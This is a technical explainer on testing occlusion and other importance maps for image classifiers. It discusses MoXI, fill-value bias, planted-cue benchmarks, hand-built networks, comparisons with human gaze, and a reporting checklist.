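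The first step of the hiding version is ordinary patch occlusion. The later steps differ from pixel flipping because the program measures all the remaining patches again after each removal instead of following a fixed ranking. These new measurements include interactions between patches. When patch 1 is already visible, the gain from revealing patch 2 is its effect alone plus the interaction between the two patches, which is negative if they carry the same information.

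To test this on pictures with known redundancy, Sumiyasu and colleagues put four handwritten digits in each picture and trained a network to add them up, counting repeated digits once. For 9, 9, 5 and 3, the answer is 17. MoXI reached higher accuracy than Shapley values when two or three digits were visible, because a second 9 adds nothing once the first is visible. Every test picture contained its largest digit twice, which is the most favourable case for MoXI.

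The main experiment used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, all of which the network classified correctly. Each photograph was divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. Patches were removed by dropping their tokens, so no fill colour was needed.

| Ranking of patches | Accuracy with 10% hidden | Accuracy with only 4% visible |
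|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 16% | 90% |
| Grad-CAM | about 79% | 2% |
| Attention rollout | about 79% | 4% |
| Sampled Shapley values | not stated | 25% |

Grad-CAM makes a map from the responses and gradients of a late layer. Ten per cent of the picture is about 20 patches and 4% is about eight, so a few well-chosen patches can decide the answer either way.

The size of MoXI's lead partly reflects how closely the method matches the test. MoXI chooses each patch by running the classifier on the same partly hidden pictures that the test uses, and it makes separate orders for hiding and revealing patches. The other methods had to use one order for both. MoXI still led when the researchers added strong noise or artificial fog to the chosen patches instead of hiding them. The main test gave similar results with DeiT-T, which is another transformer, and with ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

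A classifier may give the right answer from eight patches without relying on those same patches in the full picture. Sumiyasu and colleagues report that the search that reveals patches sometimes stops when the correct class leads with a very low probability, and that the answer can change again if the search continues. They suggest requiring a minimum probability before stopping.

The one-at-a-time search can also miss pixels that matter, whether it hides or reveals them. With nine redundant pixels, hiding any one of them leaves the score at 1, the same result as hiding a pixel that the classifier ignores. In a conjunction, revealing either part alone leaves the score at 0, as revealing an ignored pixel would. Running both versions helps, because revealing detects the redundant pixels and hiding detects the parts of the conjunction.

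### Costs, and when plain patches are adequate

The following counts are for one picture of 224 × 224 pixels. "Patches" means 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Method | Classifier runs | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding 64-pixel patch, stride 8 | 441 | No |
| MoXI, typical picture | about 1,200 revealing, 1,900 hiding | No |
| Random masks (RISE) | 4,000 to 8,000 | No |
| Backward selection over patches | 19,306 | No |
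| Shapley values from 200 random orders of patches | about 39,200 | No |
| Learned mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 300 rounds | Yes |
| SEAMS | 600 to 6,000 | Yes |

The figures for MoXI are based on the median number of steps, which was six for revealing and ten for hiding. In Sumiyasu and colleagues' timings, revealing took 0.60 seconds per picture, hiding took 1.34, and sampled Shapley values took 17.9. The thirtyfold speedup they claim therefore applies to revealing, while the speedup for hiding is about thirteenfold. SEAMS took 49.4 seconds at its full setting and 4.9 at its fastest.

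The extra runs don't always improve the results much. On ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues found that using random masks instead of the sliding 64-pixel patch improved the deletion score from 0.142 to 0.108 and the insertion score from 0.662 to 0.727, but took 18 times as many runs. Fong and Vedaldi checked how often the highest point of a map lay on the right object in about 20,000 photographs. Plain occlusion succeeded in 44.5% of cases and their learned mask in 37.5%. They hadn't expected the mask to do well, since it is meant to find a small decisive part rather than the object. In the comparison by Blücher and colleagues, however, Shapley values did clearly better than occlusion.

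Plain patch occlusion is adequate when the evidence lies in one compact region about the size of the patch, or when the question is only what happens if that region disappears. Two more runs can check the first condition, one hiding the whole high-scoring region and the other hiding everything else. If the score drops sharply in the first run but stays high in the second, the region is both necessary and sufficient, and a method that needs more computation is unlikely to change the conclusion. If the score stays high in both, there is redundant evidence elsewhere in the image. If it drops sharply in both, the region probably works only together with something outside it, although so much fill can also cause a sharp drop by itself.

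### The fill value remains

All these measures depend on the fill value, because each uses the score of a partly hidden picture. In the nine-pixel model, hiding all nine pixels with a mid-grey fill (0.5) leaves a score of 0.75, and each pixel's Shapley value drops from 0.11 to 0.03. With a white fill, the Shapley value and every other measure of the pixels' contribution are zero.

The choice of what replaces the hidden pixels matters more here than in an ordinary sliding-patch test, which covers a small part of the picture at a time. Random masks and random orders hide half of the picture on average, and a search for a sufficient region may hide nearly all of it. If a convolutional network mistakes black tiles for a crossword puzzle, it will do so in many of these runs, and averaging thousands of them won't cancel the error because it always biases the result in the same direction. Trędowicz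 and colleagues say that the regions their method, SEAMS, finds are sufficient only together with the blurred and distorted copies that fill the rest of the picture.

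## How can a test be checked against features known to matter?

If an occlusion map ranks a region as most important and blacking out that region then lowers the class score, the two results are not independent evidence that the region matters. Missingness bias, in which the fill itself changes the model's output, may have produced both. Using a different fill in the second test makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

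Retraining the classifier, as ROAR does, has a different weakness. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only one of two equally informative features. A correct map gives all the importance to the feature the model uses. If the experimenter removes that feature and retrains, the new model can reach the same accuracy with the other one, so the correct map fails the test.

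A more direct check is to train a classifier on pictures built so that a known feature determines the label, then see whether the map highlights that feature.

### Planting a cue

Suppose a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, and a specialised cancer centre supplied many of the positive ones. If that centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, the network may rely on the timestamp instead of the tissue. In a real collection nobody knows which of the two it uses. Adding a mark to one class on purpose doesn't settle the matter, because the network could still ignore the mark and use the tissue. Zhou and colleagues therefore also make the original content less informative:

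1. Take photographs from two classes. Keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, so nothing in the original photographs can predict them.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is "positive".
3. Train a network on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on new pictures. Without the cue, the expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r, so a clearly higher accuracy means that the network uses the cue.
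5. Compute the importance maps and add up the importance that falls on the cue.

Luck can raise the accuracy in step 4, but not by much. With r = 0.5 and 200 test pictures, a network that ignores the cue would reach 60% about three times in a thousand and would almost never reach 95%.

The score in step 5 is

share on the cue = sum of |importance| over the cue's pixels / sum of |importance| over all pixels

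For a nearly perfect network trained with r = 0.5, the share should be close to 100%. The chance level is the share a uniform map would get, which equals the fraction of the picture's area that the cue covers.

The scored region has to include places where a cue could have appeared but didn't. If one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has one at the bottom, the network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge. A map that marks the top edge in an image of the second class is then correct, even though there is no watermark there.

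Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks for assuming that a network uses whatever feature the experimenter planted. In Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark, networks classify the background, and a map is supposed to give high importance to a foreground that correlates with the label. But the background alone predicts the label perfectly, so a network can ignore the foreground, and a map that gives it zero importance may be right. In a 2020 benchmark, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and counted the background as the correct feature for a map to highlight. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those pictures and found that it could classify accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both together.

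### How well the maps find the cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a pair of easily confused bird species. The cue was a watermark, blur, pixel noise or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy networks classified more than 95% of the test pictures correctly. For these, the researchers computed gradient maps, smoothed gradient maps, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values).

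None of the methods reliably put nearly all the importance on the cue. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the cue covered 40% of the picture. Chance would give 40% and a perfect map 100%, so SHAP was about halfway between them. The sliding patch was not tested, so these results are indirect evidence about ordinary occlusion. The most similar method tested was LIME, which also covers patches.

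The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Occlusion should have the same problem. Covering an empty corner with black doesn't add a watermark, so the score for "no watermark" shouldn't fall, even though the empty corner determined the answer.

In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied how conspicuous the cue was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, which is a drawback because people most need a map for cues they would overlook themselves. The other combinations of method and cue showed no consistent trend.

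A method can find the cue and still get a low share. Suppose the cue is a mark of 8 × 8 pixels in a picture of 224 × 224, and the experimenter covers tiles of 32 × 32 pixels without overlap. The score drops only when the tile with the mark is covered, so the test has located the mark as precisely as the tile size allows. But the map gives the same value to all 1,024 pixels of that tile, and only 64 of them belong to the mark. The share is therefore 6%, which looks low but is 49 times the chance level. For patches, it is fairer to record how often the highest-ranked patch contains the cue.

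The same set-up can help the experimenter choose a patch size. The experimenter plants marks of several known widths, runs the test with several patch widths, and counts the successes for each combination. The results apply only to cues similar to the planted marks. A patch width that works for a compact watermark may still fail for a texture that covers the whole picture, because enough of the texture remains visible for the model to use.

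### A network with known weights

High accuracy proves that a network uses something in the planted region, but not that it uses the whole region. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures with planted objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures while relying only on the objects at the edge. A score that counted every planted object would have penalised a map for correctly leaving out the centre.

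The researchers therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network receives pictures of different-coloured patches on a dark grey background and must name the colour that covers the most pixels. Its first part detects exact colours and the next part counts their pixels, so the logit for each colour is the number of its pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights. The researchers can also make the network react randomly to colours that don't belong in the pictures, to imitate how a trained network may respond to unfamiliar input.

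Zhang and colleagues score a map by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the importance that falls on the relevant pixels. Recall is the average importance of those pixels after rescaling the map to values between −1 and 1, ignoring signs. The two are combined as

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a method passes if F₁ is at least 0.5. Occlusion passed when the fill was the true background colour, with red, green and blue all at 20. It failed with plain black, a difference of 20 steps on a scale of 255. A network that only counted the listed colours would respond to both fills in the same way. The false values with black therefore probably come from the added reaction to unfamiliar colours, which would make this a case of missingness bias with a known cause.

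LIME's result depended on how the picture was divided into superpixels. LIME failed with one common segmentation program and passed with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. This supports the earlier warning that the outlines in a superpixel map come from the segmentation.

Because the relevant pixels are known, Zhang and colleagues could also check the removal tests that researchers use to judge attribution maps. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared that ranking with the one based on the relevant pixels, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

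| Test used to rank the methods | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the reaction switched on, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct ranking. Even with it off, the two did not fully agree. This is the most direct evidence that one removal test is a poor way to evaluate another.

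The hand-built network is an easy test in one respect, because its logits are plain sums over pixels. Covering one pixel with the background colour therefore measures that pixel's contribution exactly, and the logits have no redundant pixels for single-pixel occlusion to miss. A method that fails on such a simple network is suspect, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network. Zhang and colleagues don't treat passing as a guarantee, and they didn't build a transformer.

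### Human judgement and human gaze

A map should show what the classifier uses, so checking it against what people consider important can mislead, even though outlines of objects and recordings of eye movements are easier to obtain than networks with planted cues. If a network recognises cows by the grass, a correct map marks the grass, and a map that marks the cow is wrong even if it looks sensible. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about scores that measure overlap with human annotations. A method's map can overlap perfectly with the annotated box while the model relies on something outside it.

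Gaze recordings can also show whether a network and a person attend to the same places. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared maps from three kinds of network with people's gaze on three collections of pictures. Twenty-five people without training in ornithology looked at birds to tell similar species apart, one radiologist read chest X-rays, and twenty people looked at photographs of faces with no set task.

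The networks were ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), and Vision Mamba, which processes the picture's tiles as a sequence. The researchers trained one copy of the transformer fully and another with most of its weights frozen. They made the maps from the networks' internal responses and not by sliding a patch. These are the average correlations with gaze on the test pictures:

| Network and type of map | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
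|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| ViT, LRP | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| ViT with frozen weights, LRP | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

A closer match with human gaze did not coincide with better classification. On the bird images, the fully trained ViT was more accurate than ResNet-50 (87.6% against 84.5%), although its map was less like human gaze. The maps were also made with different methods, so the differences in the table could come from the network, the method or both.

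On the X-rays, which network comes closer to the radiologist's gaze depends on the measure. Stefani and colleagues also use Jensen–Shannon similarity, which treats both maps as distributions and is 1 when they are identical. By this measure, the frozen ViT was closer to the gaze than the fully trained one (0.65 against 0.48), though it was less accurate (73.8% against 81.3%). They conclude that freezing can improve explanations of medical images. By correlation, however, the fully trained network was closer, at 0.16 against −0.04 for the frozen one.

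Vision Mamba had the highest similarity on the X-rays, 0.82, but its correlation was practically zero and its accuracy was only 63.6%. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the map covers the right region with the wrong intensities. But the similarity may not reflect location at all, because a completely flat map would score 0.81 against gaze spread evenly over two-thirds of the picture. The similarity therefore needs to be compared with that of a flat map before it can count as evidence of correct localisation.

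People viewing the faces looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the ResNet-50 maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. This difference doesn't make the maps wrong, because the mouth may well be the best evidence for telling a happy face from a sad one, and the viewers weren't trying to classify anything. Covering the mouth and then the eyes would show which the network depends on.

### Similar accuracy with different maps

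Even a correct map describes only one network, and another network can do the same task using different evidence. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's authenticity study, the masking maps of most network designs were almost unrelated, although some of those designs predicted people's ratings about equally well. For example, the predictions of Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 correlated with the average human rating at 0.62 and 0.63.

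Two networks whose predictions correlate equally well with the ratings can still be accurate on different pictures or track different properties, since a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the ratings. People rated well-made pictures as more authentic, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two ratings. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for picture quality, the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no relation to authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other designs kept correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. A map from a VGG network could therefore show accurately which regions that network uses without revealing anything specific to authenticity.

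Part of the disagreement might be noise. The researchers don't report how well masking maps agree between versions of the same design, though they do for the superpixel maps they made with LIME. Those maps had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 between ten versions of one design, far higher than between designs. However, the ten versions shared the same fixed image network and differed only in a small trained part at the end and in the pictures used for training. Full retraining might have produced less agreement.

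How closely two networks' maps agree also depends on the subject of the pictures. In the gaze study, the maps of ResNet-50 and the fully trained ViT correlated at 0.74 on birds and 0.70 on faces, but at 0.22 on chest X-rays. Birds and faces have a few distinctive parts that most networks may learn to use, whereas signs of disease can spread across the lungs.

One network's map is therefore weak evidence about the task itself. An occlusion test can support the claim that a particular network stops recognizing a bird's species when the beak is covered. The claim that the beak is what distinguishes the species needs more evidence, such as the same effect in several networks of different designs, or a network that fails to learn the species from pictures without beaks. Averaging the predictions of many networks doesn't remove the problem. In the authenticity study, the average of all 60 networks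 had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, higher than any single design, but its map still shows what the networks use rather than what people use.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance maps of any kind. Some items, such as the path of Integrated Gradients, don't apply to occlusion. The table adapts the rest to a pixel-occlusion test and adds the details that changed results in the experiments above. The entries on the right are invented examples.

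| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and recorded output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| Picture size, patch sizes and stride | 224 × 224 pixels; squares of 16, 32 and 64 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time |
| Fill values, and whether they apply before or after normalisation | Black and the average colour, both before normalisation |
| Treatment of the map | Signed values, averaged where patches overlap, same colour scale for all pictures |
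| Control for the fill | Equal squares at 99 random places in the same picture |
| Number and choice of pictures | 500 drawn at random from the test set, including misclassified ones |
| Check with a known cue | Highest-ranked patch contained the planted mark in 90 of 100 pictures |
| Check with random weights | Maps changed completely after randomising the network |
| Number of networks | Three designs, each trained five times |
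| Known weaknesses | Two objects of the same class may hide each other's importance |

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking a map by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change and still be wrong with both sets of weights.

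Testing more pictures makes it safer to generalize from the result. If the highest-ranked patch contains the planted mark in 90 of 100 pictures, the margin of error is about six percentage points. No meaningful margin can be calculated from three hand-picked photographs, so the report should call them illustrations.
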